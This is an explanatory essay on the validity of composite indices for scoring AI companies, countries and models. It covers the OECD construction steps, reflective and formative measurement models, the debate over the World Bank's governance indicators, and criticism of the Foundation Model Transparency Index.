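# Validity problems in composite indices for scoring AI systems and their outputs

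## What a composite index is and how one is built

A composite index is a single number that combines several different kinds of measurement. The best known is probably the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one score per country. Researchers, nonprofits and companies now build similar indices to grade AI companies on safety, compare countries on how responsibly they govern AI, and summarize a model's results on many tests.

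The components of a composite index share no common unit. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), in *State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development*, adopted a definition based on this point and added that there is no obvious way to weight the components either. Gross domestic product also adds up unlike things, such as haircuts and steel, but market prices determine how much each counts, and economists have spent decades on the theory behind the sum. There is no equivalent of a price for adding a company's whistleblowing policy to its test results, so somebody has to decide how much each should count.

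An indicator is one scored item in an index, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train a model. Builders usually group their indicators into domains, each with its own subtotal or grade ("dimension", "pillar" and "component" mean much the same). The arithmetic can be simple. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* describes nine country-level projects, including the AI and Democratic Values Index, which consists of twelve questions. A country earns one point for each yes, half a point for a partial answer and nothing for a no. Two of the nine, Stanford University's AI Index Report and the European Commission's AI Watch Index, are not actually composite indices, because they present many indicators side by side without combining them into an overall number.

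### The main kinds of AI index

Company safety grades are based on expert judgement of a firm's practices. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies. Company transparency scores count what developers disclose, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Country indices of responsible AI compare laws, institutions and safeguards across states. For the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI, the Global Center on AI Governance had more than 150 researchers collect and validate evidence. Capability indices average a model's results on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that uses nine benchmarks. Scores for single outputs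 give one number to one chatbot answer, perhaps by combining separate ratings of accuracy, clarity and tone.

Capability indices and output scores assess the AI system itself, while the other indices cover companies and governments and depend heavily on what those bodies have written down or chosen to reveal.

### Construct, reliability and validity

A construct is the quality an index is meant to measure. Safety, transparency and responsibility are constructs, and nobody can observe them directly. An assessor can find out whether a company let outsiders test a model before release and infer something about how safely the company operates, though that inference may be unsound.

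Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same score. Construct validity, a separate property, is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct.

Suppose someone scores the safety of AI companies by counting the pages of their published safety policies. Ten people count the pages of one company's policy on two consecutive days, and all ten get 48 both times. The count is a very reliable measure of length, but it is a very poor measure of safety because the company could raise its score by using a larger typeface.

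A score still has to be reliable to be worth much. If two reviewers read the same evidence about a company and one gives it a B while the other gives it an F, at least one of them is wrong, and a reader cannot tell which.

A composite index can fail to measure anything in particular even when each of its indicators is accurate and a sensible measure of the narrow thing it covers. For example, anyone can count pages of policy, safety staff and outside tests, but it is not clear what the average of those three counts would measure.

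### The ten steps of the OECD handbook

Most advice on building composite indices comes from work on countries. The standard text is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, produced with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Supporting policies with Composite Indicators and Scoreboards*, the Centre calls its own handbook the reference report for practitioners. The handbook's ten steps are a convenient outline of the decisions any builder faces, whether the index covers countries, companies or models.

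The handbook's running example is the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001. Its eight indicators, in four groups, range from patents per head to years of schooling.

1. Theoretical framework. The builders define what they want to measure, divide it into domains and set rules for admitting indicators. Ideally they start from what is worth measuring and only then ask what data exist.
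2. Data selection. They choose indicators for relevance, soundness and coverage. Where the right data are lacking they may use a proxy, for example the number of employees with access to a computer in place of the number who use one.
3. Imputation of missing data. They fill gaps with estimates, or drop the incomplete cases. The dangerous gaps are those that depend on the missing value itself, as when rich households decline to report their income, and no statistical test can detect that pattern.
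4. Multivariate analysis. They study how the indicators correlate, and check whether the groupings in the data resemble the domains in the framework.
5. Normalisation. They put all the indicators on a common scale, such as 0 to 1, since nobody can add patents to years of schooling.
6. Weighting and aggregation. They decide how much each indicator counts and which formula combines them. This includes deciding whether a strong result in one place may offset a weak one elsewhere.
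7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. They recompute the index under other defensible choices and report how far the scores and ranks move.
8. Back to the data. They take the total apart again to see what drives it. Finland led the Technology Achievement Index largely on its internet and university figures, with patents as its one weak spot.
9. Links to other variables. They compare the index with things that ought to go along with it. Countries that score high on technology achievement should also be fairly rich, and most are, though a correlation of this sort leaves open which causes which.
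10. Presentation. They choose tables and charts that convey the result quickly without distorting it.

The sequence is ideal, and a choice at one step constrains the others. The Joint Research Centre has since changed the order somewhat. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* makes weighting and aggregation separate steps and puts the main check on correlations after aggregation, when the builders can see whether some indicators count for too much or too little in the total. According to the guide, defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to two thirds of the project.

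Some of these steps are hard to apply to AI companies. Missing data is difficult to handle because a firm with poor safety practices has an obvious reason not to disclose them, which is the same problem as with rich households. Multivariate analysis is harder still. The OECD and the Joint Research Centre advise against it when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators. The Future of Life Institute has 37 indicators for nine companies, and Stanford CRFM has about eight times as many indicators as companies. On that advice, the builders of company indices should skip multivariate analysis, but they then lose one of the usual ways to check whether their indicators actually group into the domains the framework defines.

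A larger limitation, which applies to every index, is that the ten steps are mostly a guide to technical quality. The handbook's motto for the first step is "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", but the OECD and the Joint Research Centre do not say which definitions are good. They leave that judgement to experts in each field. They also list several subjects for future editions, including criteria for deciding whether an indicator is appropriate and the connection between composites and the measurement theory that psychologists developed for tests. Construct validity depends mainly on those subjects.

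The OECD reports that it followed the handbook's steps when it built a set of composites from survey answers, and that it ran statistical analyses to ensure validity and reliability. One of its tools was Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises as the items in a scale correlate more strongly with one another. The OECD takes the result to imply that the items capture the same underlying concept. But alpha cannot show that this is the concept the composite is named after. For example, the page count and word count of a safety policy would correlate almost perfectly, yet a composite of the two would measure the policy's length.

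### Three invented companies

The later steps use an example of three imaginary AI companies, each scored from 0 to 100 in three domains: how well it tests its models for dangerous behaviour, how well its internal governance works, and how much it discloses to the public. The last column is the arithmetic mean of the three scores, with equal weights.

| Company | Testing | Governance | Disclosure | Equal-weight mean |
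|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60.0 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 75 | 61.7 |

Company C comes first, with (40 + 70 + 75) / 3 = 61.7. Companies A and B tie at 60.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is hard to interpret. C leads although its testing is the weakest of the three. A and B tie although they have very little in common. B is middling throughout, while A tests its models thoroughly, is well run and tells the public almost nothing. A reader might reasonably object to C's lead if the column were headed "safety", and A's tie with B would look absurd if it were headed "openness". We cannot tell which objection is right because nobody has yet said what the total is supposed to measure.

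Real indices show the same pattern. The Artificial Analysis index weights four categories equally. In a snapshot from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Someone choosing a model for office work or for a laboratory would learn rather little from the overall score.

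### The case for and against

The OECD and the Joint Research Centre list arguments on both sides, adapted from Saisana and Tarantola. In favour, a composite summarises a complicated reality for decision-makers, and most readers find one number easier to interpret than a long list of indicators. It can track progress over time. It shortens the visible set of indicators while keeping the underlying data available, or lets the builders fit more information into the same space. It also puts performance on the political agenda, helps to communicate with lay readers and promotes accountability.

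However, a badly built or misread composite may mislead people, and even a good one encourages simplistic conclusions. People may misuse it to support a policy they already favour, and the choice of indicators and weights can become a political dispute. A composite may hide serious failings in some dimensions, as the score of 60 hides company A's poor disclosure, making it harder to see what needs fixing. It may also lead to bad policy if it leaves out whatever is difficult to measure.

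Several of these objections are conditional. The OECD and the Joint Research Centre write that a composite may disguise failings *if* the construction process is not transparent, but transparency doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. The toy table is constructed completely transparently, and the score of 60 still hides the 10. Transparency lets a careful reader go back and find the failing, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the ranking. Saisana and Tarantola had listed a more practical remedy in 2002, which was to use the composite together with its component indicators. They had also listed a drawback that the later version leaves out, that a composite needs more data because every indicator must have values.

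People have long disagreed about whether to compute a total at all. The handbook quotes the economist Andrew Sharpe, who in 2004 divided the field into aggregators and non-aggregators. Non-aggregators would stop once they have a good set of indicators, because they regard the weights in any total as arbitrary. Aggregators go further for two reasons. They believe that a summary number can capture something real, and that it attracts the attention of the media and therefore of policy makers. These reasons are independent, so a total could attract attention even if it measured nothing real.

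The OECD and the Joint Research Centre do not take a side in this dispute. They hold that a composite is justified by its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance by peers, and that building one relies more on craftsmanship than on universal scientific rules. This is a modest standard, and it depends heavily on the purpose. In 2026 the OECD published its own composite on national AI policy, the OECD.AI Index, whose five components match the five recommendations to governments in the OECD's AI Principles. The OECD describes the index as a way to compare countries' relative strengths, says it is not intended as a ranking, and asks readers to interpret year-to-year changes with care because the indicators and data may also change.

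## Defining what an index measures, and the dispute over the World Bank's governance indicators

Company C tops the toy ranking with 61.7, but whether it deserves to depends on what the total measures. The builders have to define this in words and also say how the indicators relate to it, which they can do in two standard ways. The choice matters because evidence that supports one kind of index can be irrelevant to the other.

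### Reflective and formative models

In a reflective model, one hidden quality causes all the indicators:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score on indicator i, η (eta) is the hidden quality, and λᵢ (lambda), the loading, is how strongly that quality affects the indicator. The error term, εᵢ, is everything else that affects the score.

In a formative model, the indicators together make up the quality:

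η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

Each γ (gamma) is the contribution of one indicator, and ζ (zeta) is whatever part of the quality the indicators leave out. Most composite indices drop ζ, so the construct exactly equals the weighted sum of the indicators.

Drunkenness, for example, can be measured with either a reflective or a formative measure. A police officer might use a reflective measure, judging how drunk someone is from balance, reaction time and slurred speech, which are all effects of being drunk. A bartender might instead use a formative measure, adding up the beer, wine and spirits the person has had.

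The marketing researchers Cheryl Jarvis, Scott MacKenzie and Philip Podsakoff set out four differences between the models in a 2003 review of how their field had confused them. One is the direction of causation. Drinking another beer makes a person drunker, whereas poor balance is an effect of being drunk, so holding on to a rail improves their balance without sobering them up.

Reflective indicators are also roughly interchangeable. The officer can skip the balance test and still measure the same thing, only less precisely. But if the bartender leaves out spirits, the tally no longer measures total alcohol consumed, and a person who drank only whisky is scored as sober.

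The models also differ in the correlations they imply. If the errors are independent of one another, the covariance of any two reflective indicators is λᵢλⱼ times the variance of η. If all variables are standardised to a variance of 1 and all loadings are 0.8, any two indicators should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The formative equation does not require its indicators to correlate. Beer drinkers may avoid wine, for example, without making the bartender's total any less valid.

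Finally, reflective indicators should share their causes and effects, since whatever makes someone drunker will worsen their balance, reactions and speech. Formative indicators don't have to, since a tax on beer, for example, changes how much beer people drink and may lead them to drink more spirits.

A high Cronbach's alpha, the statistic the OECD used to check its survey composites, is therefore useful evidence for a reflective index but close to irrelevant for a formative one. In the toy table, testing and disclosure correlate at −0.98. Three companies are far too few to support any conclusion, but suppose the pattern held for thirty. This would seriously undermine the index if a single quality called safety were supposed to raise both scores. If safety simply consists of testing, governance and disclosure, the correlation would only show that the companies in the industry that test most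 disclose least.

The builders of a formative index have to show that its components cover the definition, that each component belongs in the index, and that the weights are right. Correlations among the components cannot establish any of this. Estimating the weights requires data on at least two separate effects of the construct, besides the components themselves.

### Measurement models in computing

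Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this way of thinking to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Many automated systems depend on qualities that nobody can observe, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending or a teacher's effectiveness, and developers often treat a convenient number as if it were the quality itself. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to write down a measurement model, an explicit, usually statistical, statement of how the observed data relate to the unobserved construct, so that other people can dispute its assumptions.

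American hospitals used software to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's health costs and used the prediction as a measure of health needs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the scores understated how ill Black patients were. The cost predictions were fairly accurate, so checking only their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

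Few AI indices come with a measurement model, so readers have to guess which kind would suit. Transparency, as company indices measure it, looks mostly formative. A developer that publishes its training compute is more transparent to that extent, whatever it does about its data sources, and dropping the question would make the score cover less. In a reflective model, a general willingness to be open would drive every disclosure. Someone studying corporate attitudes might prefer that model, and would then be right to drop a question whose answers don't correlate with the rest. But someone who wants to know what the public can find out might consider the same question the most useful on the list.

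If safety means a low chance of serious harm, then a company's policies, staffing and outside tests are causes of safety, like the drinks in the bartender's total, while accidents and dangerous behaviour by its AI models are effects of poor safety, like slurred speech. An index that averages the two kinds together fits neither measurement model. Safety indicators are also harder to weight than transparency indicators. How much a disclosure about compute should count towards transparency depends largely on one's values, but how much a whistleblowing policy lowers the chance of a catastrophe is a factual question, and nobody knows the answer because catastrophes are too rare to supply the data.

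Capability indices probably come closest to the reflective model, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

### How the World Bank combines opinions about governance

The most disputed case is the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which economists at the World Bank first published in 1999. The indicators score more than 200 economies on six dimensions: Control of Corruption, Rule of Law, Government Effectiveness, Regulatory Quality, Political Stability, and Voice and Accountability. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, uses them to help decide which countries qualify for its programmes. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024), Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay, who ran the project for most of its life, count over 25,000 citations of its methodology papers. They never merged the six scores into one because they thought the result would be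 too broad to interpret.

All the data behind the World Bank's governance indicators are opinions. Some come from surveys of households and firms, and others from experts at development banks, nonprofits and companies that sell risk ratings. Kaufmann and Kraay use opinions partly because corruption leaves no paper trail, and partly because a good law may have little effect in practice.

Their method of combining the sources is an unobserved components model, which treats each source as a noisy signal of something hidden. For each dimension the equation is:

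y(c,k) = α(k) + β(k) × [g(c) + ε(c,k)]

The score that source k gives country c is y(c,k). The country's true level of governance is g(c), scaled so that the world average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The terms α(k) and β(k) convert governance to the source's scale, since one source may score out of six and another out of ten, and a source may use only the top half of its range. The source's error for that country is ε(c,k), and the variance of the source's errors is σ²(k). The calculation has five steps.

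1. Estimate α, β and σ² for the sources with worldwide coverage, using the way their scores vary and correlate. For a regional source, estimate them by regressing its scores on a preliminary governance estimate from the worldwide sources.
2. Undo each source's scale by computing (y − α) / β.
3. Give each source a weight of (1/σ²) / (1 + S), where S is the sum of 1/σ² over all the sources that cover the country. The quantity 1/σ² is the source's precision.
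4. Multiply each rescaled score by its weight and add up the results. The sum is the governance estimate.
5. Compute the standard error, 1/√(1 + S), and multiply it by 1.64 to get a 90% margin of error.

Suppose three sources rate a country, with error variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their precisions are 4, 2 and 1, so 1 + S is 8 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the rescaled scores are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.85. The weights sum to 0.875 instead of 1, which moves the estimate slightly towards the world average. This is sensible when the evidence is imperfect. The standard error is 1/√8, or about 0.35, and the 90% interval runs from 0.27 to 1.43.

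Publishing these intervals is a considerable strength, though they are often wide. Kaufmann and Kraay report that two countries' intervals do not overlap in 61% of comparisons within a dimension and year. Changes over time are much harder to detect. Only 0.2% of one-year changes and 13% of changes between 1996 and 2023 pass the same test, so a reported rise or fall since the previous year is almost always smaller than the margin of error.

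The equation is a reflective model with extra terms for the scales, but the definitions of the six dimensions read more like those of a formative model. Kaufmann and Kraay defined Voice and Accountability as covering citizens' ability to choose their government, together with free expression, free association and free media. A government could hold clean elections and still jail journalists. The model puts such divergence into the error term, which covers both a source's mistakes and any gap between what the source measures and the broader concept. A source that measured press freedom perfectly would therefore count as noisy wherever press freedom diverged from the other components, and the model would give it less weight. That is reasonable if press freedom is a symptom of some underlying trait, but hard to defend if it is part of what Voice and Accountability means.

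### Errors that the sources share

The weights are based on the assumption that different sources make independent errors. Under that assumption, two sources can agree closely only if both are accurate, so sources that agree with each other receive more weight. This reasoning fails if they agree for another reason. In the extreme case, which Kaufmann and Kraay describe, one source copies another, so the two agree perfectly but the copy adds no information.

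In a milder case, three equally good sources each have an error variance of 1. Analysts at two of them read each other's reports, so their errors correlate at 0.6, while the third works independently. The first two sources then correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.5 with the third. If errors are assumed to be independent, the 0.8 can only be due to accuracy, so the model estimates an error variance of 0.25 for each of the pair and 2.2 for the third. Each of the pair then gets about five and a half times as much influence on the estimate as the third. Under the correct weights, each would have less influence than the third, because the two partly repeat each other. The margin of error comes out at ±0.53 when it should be about ±1.08.

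Kaufmann and Kraay have acknowledged the problem since 1999. They cannot measure it directly, because governance and the errors are both unobserved and any correlation between two sources could come from either. They ran two indirect checks.

Kaufmann and Kraay first compared four commercial risk raters with two surveys of company managers. Raters might well copy one another, but they are less likely to share errors with the managers. On five of the six dimensions, the raters correlated no more closely with one another than with the surveys, and their agreement did not grow over time. Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. They also recomputed the indicators with equal weights, and for 2023 the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.97 to 0.99. Despite these high correlations, the equal-weight score fell outside the original 90% interval for 24% of countries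 on Political Stability and 17% on Rule of Law.

Both checks are useful, and they make it less likely that the raters simply copied one another. But neither can detect an error common to every source. If all the raters and all the managers rate countries with booming economies too highly, their scores will agree, equal weights will reproduce the error, and the model will treat it as part of governance. Kaufmann and Kraay chose the six sources in their first check because all of them assess governance from a business point of view. That makes the sources comparable, but it also means the check could not have detected a bias common to business people.

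### Are the raters biased?

In *Growth and Governance: Models, Measures, and Mechanisms* (2007), Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued that business people like low taxes and light regulation and may give better marks to governments that provide them. They also suspected a halo effect, in which raters see a growing economy and infer a competent government. In their regressions, which controlled for income, education and population, countries that had grown faster over the previous two years received better marks on the World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator.

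Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006) replied in *Growth and Governance*, which circulated before both papers appeared in the same journal. They argued that if managers had a distinctive idea of good government, their ratings should correlate poorly with those of people who do not share their interests. Yet for Government Effectiveness, a large survey of managers correlated at 0.70 with a survey of African citizens, at 0.74 with the World Bank's own staff assessments and at 0.76 with the ratings of Freedom House, a nonprofit. Its correlation with one other survey of firms was only 0.43, which counts against the idea that businesses share a uniform view.

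Other correlations in the same comparison give the critics more support. The managers' responses correlated most closely with those of commercial risk raters, who sell mainly to business clients, at 0.73 to 0.88. The correlation with a survey of Latin American citizens was 0.52. Kaufmann and colleagues plausibly attribute the Latin American figure to a vague question about trust in government, and they report 0.77 when the questions in both surveys are about the police. The surveys also cover different sets of countries, so small differences between the correlations mean little.

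Their reply on the halo effect is stronger. They repeated the critics' regression for all six dimensions and seven years, and recent growth had a significant positive effect in 32 of the 42 cases. Then they replaced income with its logarithm, which is standard practice, and swapped the education measure for one available in about 150 countries instead of about 100. The effect was then significantly positive in only six cases and significantly negative in seven. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which one altered the result, but a finding that disappears so easily is not a sound basis for rejecting the indicators.

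They also argued that recent growth and high governance scores could go together without any halo effect, because good government may produce decades of growth, and a country that has grown for decades has usually grown recently too. When they added growth over the previous 20 years to the regression, recent growth was significant in only one of five years. Even in the critics' own specification, the supposed halo effect accounted for between 1.6% and 5.6% of the variation in scores.

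So the case for a large halo effect from short bursts of growth is weak, but one from long-run growth is harder to rule out. Raters may think well of a country because it has prospered for a generation, and a regression in which long-run growth predicts good ratings is equally consistent with that. Kaufmann and colleagues reply that long-run growth also predicts an independent measure of civil service professionalism that Kurtz and Schrank themselves admired. The comparison is a good idea, but it covers only 31 countries at a single point in time.

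One of the sources discussed in the exchange, the risk-rating company DRI, described its scores as the likelihood of a decline in government staff that would reduce growth within a year. Taken literally, this definition makes growth part of the measure of governance. Kaufmann and colleagues talked to DRI's staff and concluded that the wording was marketing language and that the company was simply rating the civil service. They may be right, but someone relying on the published description could not have known that.

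### Six indicators or one

The six scores are strongly correlated with one another. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?* (2010), by Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack, tests two explanations. In the causal model, the dimensions affect one another; for example, unaccountable governments become corrupt. In the measurement model, a single factor, good government, underlies all six. Both models fit the data well. Langbein and Knack concluded that the indicators appear to measure one broad concept instead of six distinct ones, and they doubted whether the indicators measure what their names describe.

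Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), in *Response to: "The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None"*, point out that the two tests amount to the same test. With two variables, the fit of the regression is the square of their correlation, and the share of variation that a common factor explains depends on the same correlation. If that correlation is high, both models are bound to fit. They compare the case to education and earnings, which correlate either because schooling teaches useful skills or because clever people get more of both. Neither explanation implies that years of schooling is a bad measure of education.

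Kaufmann and Kraay are right about the statistics, and the charge of tautology fails. But the comparison with education and earnings is too generous to the indicators. Researchers can get years of schooling from a school and earnings from an employer, so they have separate evidence that these are two things. Many of the governance sources rate several dimensions at once, sometimes using the same analyst. Kaufmann and Kraay say this overlap may explain some of the correlation among the six indicators, and they give it as one reason for not computing an overall index.

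The correlations cannot show whether the six scores measure one thing or six. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a suitable test in 1959. It could be applied to two organisations that each rate countries on both corruption and the rule of law. If the dimensions are distinct and the raters can tell them apart, the two corruption scores should agree better with each other than either does with the same organisation's score for the rule of law. If each organisation's own scores agree best, they probably reflect its general impression of the country. Neither side ran the test, so Langbein and Knack's doubt about six separate measures is still reasonable, even though their argument for it was poor.

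### The demand for construct validity

Thomas (2009) raised the broadest objection in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*. Earlier critics had complained of bias and poor comparability, but Thomas asked whether any evidence showed that the indicators measured what they were named after. Without such evidence, users might be relying on wrong data and not just poor data. The objection did not concern reliability, and Thomas credited the project with paying considerable attention to measurement error.

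In *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009) rejected construct validity as a test. They described it as a tool from 1950s psychology that economists do not use, and offered as evidence that a standard dictionary of economics had no entry for it. They also divided the demand for construct validity into two parts and answered each.

One part is content validity, which means that the definition is clear and fits some theory. Thomas had objected that the project defined voice and the rule of law differently from leading scholars. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that scholars do not agree on these definitions, and that nobody could measure governance if scholars had to agree first. They added that anyone with a better definition was free to build a better index.

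Much of this is reasonable. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about fairness, which people define in conflicting but defensible ways. But when a definition is contested, a score supports fewer conclusions. A user who takes "rule of law" to mean that courts restrain the government will be misled by a score that also covers the likelihood of crime, however well the World Bank measures crime. And a critic need not build a rival index to point out that the existing one lacks evidence.

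The other part is convergent and discriminant validity. A good measure should correlate with things that are theoretically related to its construct, and not with things that are theoretically unrelated. Kaufmann and colleagues think this is backwards, because researchers should use data to test theories. To illustrate, they invent a theory that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt, as Australia and Zimbabwe might suggest. Their corruption score fails the test because it correlates at only −0.06 with alphabetical order. A "measure" of corruption based on the alphabetical order of countries' three-letter codes passes, with a correlation of 0.85.

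The joke works only because the theory is silly. Psychologists who use convergent validity require a measure to agree with several well-supported relationships, so that no single dubious theory determines whether the measure is judged valid. If a thermometer reads 40 degrees in ice water, we conclude that the thermometer is wrong because the temperature of ice water is well established.

The argument still contains a sound warning, and Kaufmann and colleagues add a serious example. Suppose researchers pick the corruption measure that correlates best with national income, then use it to test whether corruption keeps countries poor. They will find the link they expected because they chose the measure that would show it. Evidence used to validate an index should therefore be separate from the questions people will later use it to answer.

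However, Kaufmann and colleagues do not keep to their own position, because they defend the indicators with good arguments for construct validity. Their main reply to Kurtz and Schrank was that managers, citizens and development banks give similar ratings, and agreement between different methods is the textbook form of convergent evidence. Kaufmann and Kraay also mention that the indicators help predict which governments will have trouble paying their debts.

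Their last complaint was that Thomas had shown no practical harm and had run no tests, although almost all the data were public. That is true, so the critique gives no reason to think the indicators are wrong. Thomas did establish that whoever names a score has the burden of showing that it measures what the name says. Agreement among sources is decent evidence that the indicators reflect something real about how well countries are run, but much weaker evidence that the Rule of Law score measures the rule of law in particular.

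### What the current edition changed

The World Bank scrapped its Doing Business index in 2021 after irregularities in the data, and in early 2023 it commissioned an outside review of the governance indicators. The World Bank's *External Review of the Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024) makes six recommendations, including more sources from poorer countries, tests of alternative weights, and "health warnings" about limitations and possible biases. None of the six is to gather evidence that each dimension measures the concept it is named after. A new team then took over the project and revised the method. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the revised method. In October 2026 the World Bank extended the scores to cover 2025 (World Bank, *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026*, 2026).

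The old method set the world average to zero every year, so scores could show a country improving only relative to others. The new model lets the world average change and keeps each source's scale and precision fixed over time. The team also added a score from 0 to 100. A hypothetical country with the worst possible mark on every worldwide source would get 0, and one with the best possible marks would get 100. A score of 60 therefore places a country between the worst and best answers the questionnaires allow, which may not be the limits of bad and good government.

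Jiang and colleagues added three household surveys and dropped three sources, two of which came from single national governments. Leaving out any one of the 35 sources gives scores that correlate with the full version at 0.96 or more, and weighting the sources equally again makes little difference. The weighting formula is unchanged and still assumes that the sources' errors are independent, and comparisons like these cannot detect a bias that all the sources share. Other changes make it harder to tell whether the indicators measure six dimensions of governance or only one. For example, an indicator may now count towards two dimensions, which, as the team notes, mechanically raises the correlation between them.

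The most revealing change is to the definition of Voice and Accountability, which no longer mentions freedom of association and assembly. The team removed 27 political indicators, mostly from Voice and Accountability and Political Stability. It kept political indicators only where published research tied them to economic or development outcomes, and dropped some because they were too vague or outside a government's control. It removed freedom of association and assembly because the evidence of economic benefits was modest.

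This comes close to what Kaufmann and colleagues warned against in 2009. Economists use these scores to study whether good governance helps countries develop, but the World Bank now selects some of the component indicators because earlier research found that what they measure helps countries develop. This biases the scores towards showing that good governance helps development. The circularity is milder than in the 2009 example because the team relied on published findings about each concept and did not pick the indicators that correlated best with income.

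On both dimensions, scores calculated with and without the 27 indicators correlate at 0.99, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. On a reflective reading they are right, because indicators of one underlying quality should be interchangeable. On a formative reading, the World Bank removed freedom of assembly from the meaning of Voice and Accountability and the scores hardly changed, so they can never have been a sensitive measure of freedom of assembly. The World Bank itself advises users that the six scores are often too coarse to guide particular reforms, and suggests looking at the individual indicators.

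## How the choice of indicators decides what is measured

In a formative index, the indicators make up the quality being measured, so choosing them defines it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a good example because its builders publish every question and score, and they replaced most of the questions in 2025.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT-4, that is trained on a broad range of data and used by other people to build products. A team of researchers mostly from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored the developers of these models in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each time, the team checked 100 yes-or-no indicators for each developer's flagship model and gave one point for each yes.

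The indicators follow the supply chain. The upstream domain covers what goes into a model, such as data, human labour and computing power. The model domain covers the model's properties, including its size, capabilities and risks. The downstream domain covers distribution, rules for users and effects on society. The 2023 list had 32 upstream indicators, 33 model indicators and 35 downstream ones. Since every indicator is worth one point, a domain's nominal weight is the number of indicators the team wrote for it.

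Stanford CRFM's transparency index gives developers points for disclosure, not for good conduct. In its example, a company that admits to paying its data workers one cent an hour gets the point for wages, while a company that pays $20 but doesn't disclose it gets nothing. This is the right rule for measuring transparency, but it means the total score does not measure how responsible a company is. The team also set a low bar in 2023, usually rounding up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point and giving points to developers that openly said they did not share the information.

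The mix of questions affected the first ranking. Meta came first with 54 points and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, came second with 53. But Hugging Face scored 21 of the 32 upstream points, which cover how companies make their models, and Meta scored 14. OpenAI finished one point ahead of Stability AI, although it scored only 7 upstream points to Stability AI's 16. A team that cared mainly about upstream practices would have written more questions about them, and could easily have reversed both results.

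| Edition | Developers scored | Source of information | Indicators | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team's search of public documents | Original 100 | 37 | Meta, 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the developers | Same 100 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 reports from developers, 6 from the team | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | IBM, 95 |

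### The objection that it measures documentation

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index drew a detailed critique within the month. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and Skowron (2023) argued that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, hosts a later version of the critique with some corrections.

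The critics' main example is BLOOM-Z, the model the index's builders used to score Hugging Face. It came from BigScience, a large research collaboration that tried to make its work as open as possible. The critics were not neutral, since they had taken part in BigScience or belonged to institutions that had. Two of the index's builders had contributed to BLOOM, the project's earlier model.

Anyone can download BLOOM-Z and run it privately, so Hugging Face cannot know how many people the model affects or which industries use it without spying on users. BLOOM-Z still lost points for not disclosing these things, and for not describing policies on user data, although the project collected none. By EleutherAI's count, more than ten of the 100 questions could not apply to BLOOM-Z or to any other research model under a permissive licence.

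The critics also objected that the index gave too few points for the central acts of openness. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and study the model directly. Lambert and the other critics first wrote, wrongly, that the index gave no credit for releasing weights. In the corrected version, they count one point out of 100 for weights and two for access to the training data. GPT-4 scored 48, five points behind BLOOM-Z, although OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data from its technical report.

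Some topics counted several times. One indicator measured whether a developer describes its model's limitations, another whether it demonstrates them, and a third whether outsiders have evaluated them. The critics see these as levels of a single answer. If they are right, using three indicators tripled the weight of limitations, although no one had decided that the topic should count for more.

Some critics also object to counting written discussion of possible harms as transparency, arguing that a gun maker does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The objection is sound for generic warnings but goes too far if it covers every question about risk. A gun maker does become more transparent by publishing its records of misfires, as does a developer that publishes the results of its risk tests. In the second edition, 12 of the 14 developers described risks,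 but only five had evaluated unintentional harms and four had evaluated intentional misuse. Companies collect the easy points first, so an index with many easy indicators will make them look more open than they are.

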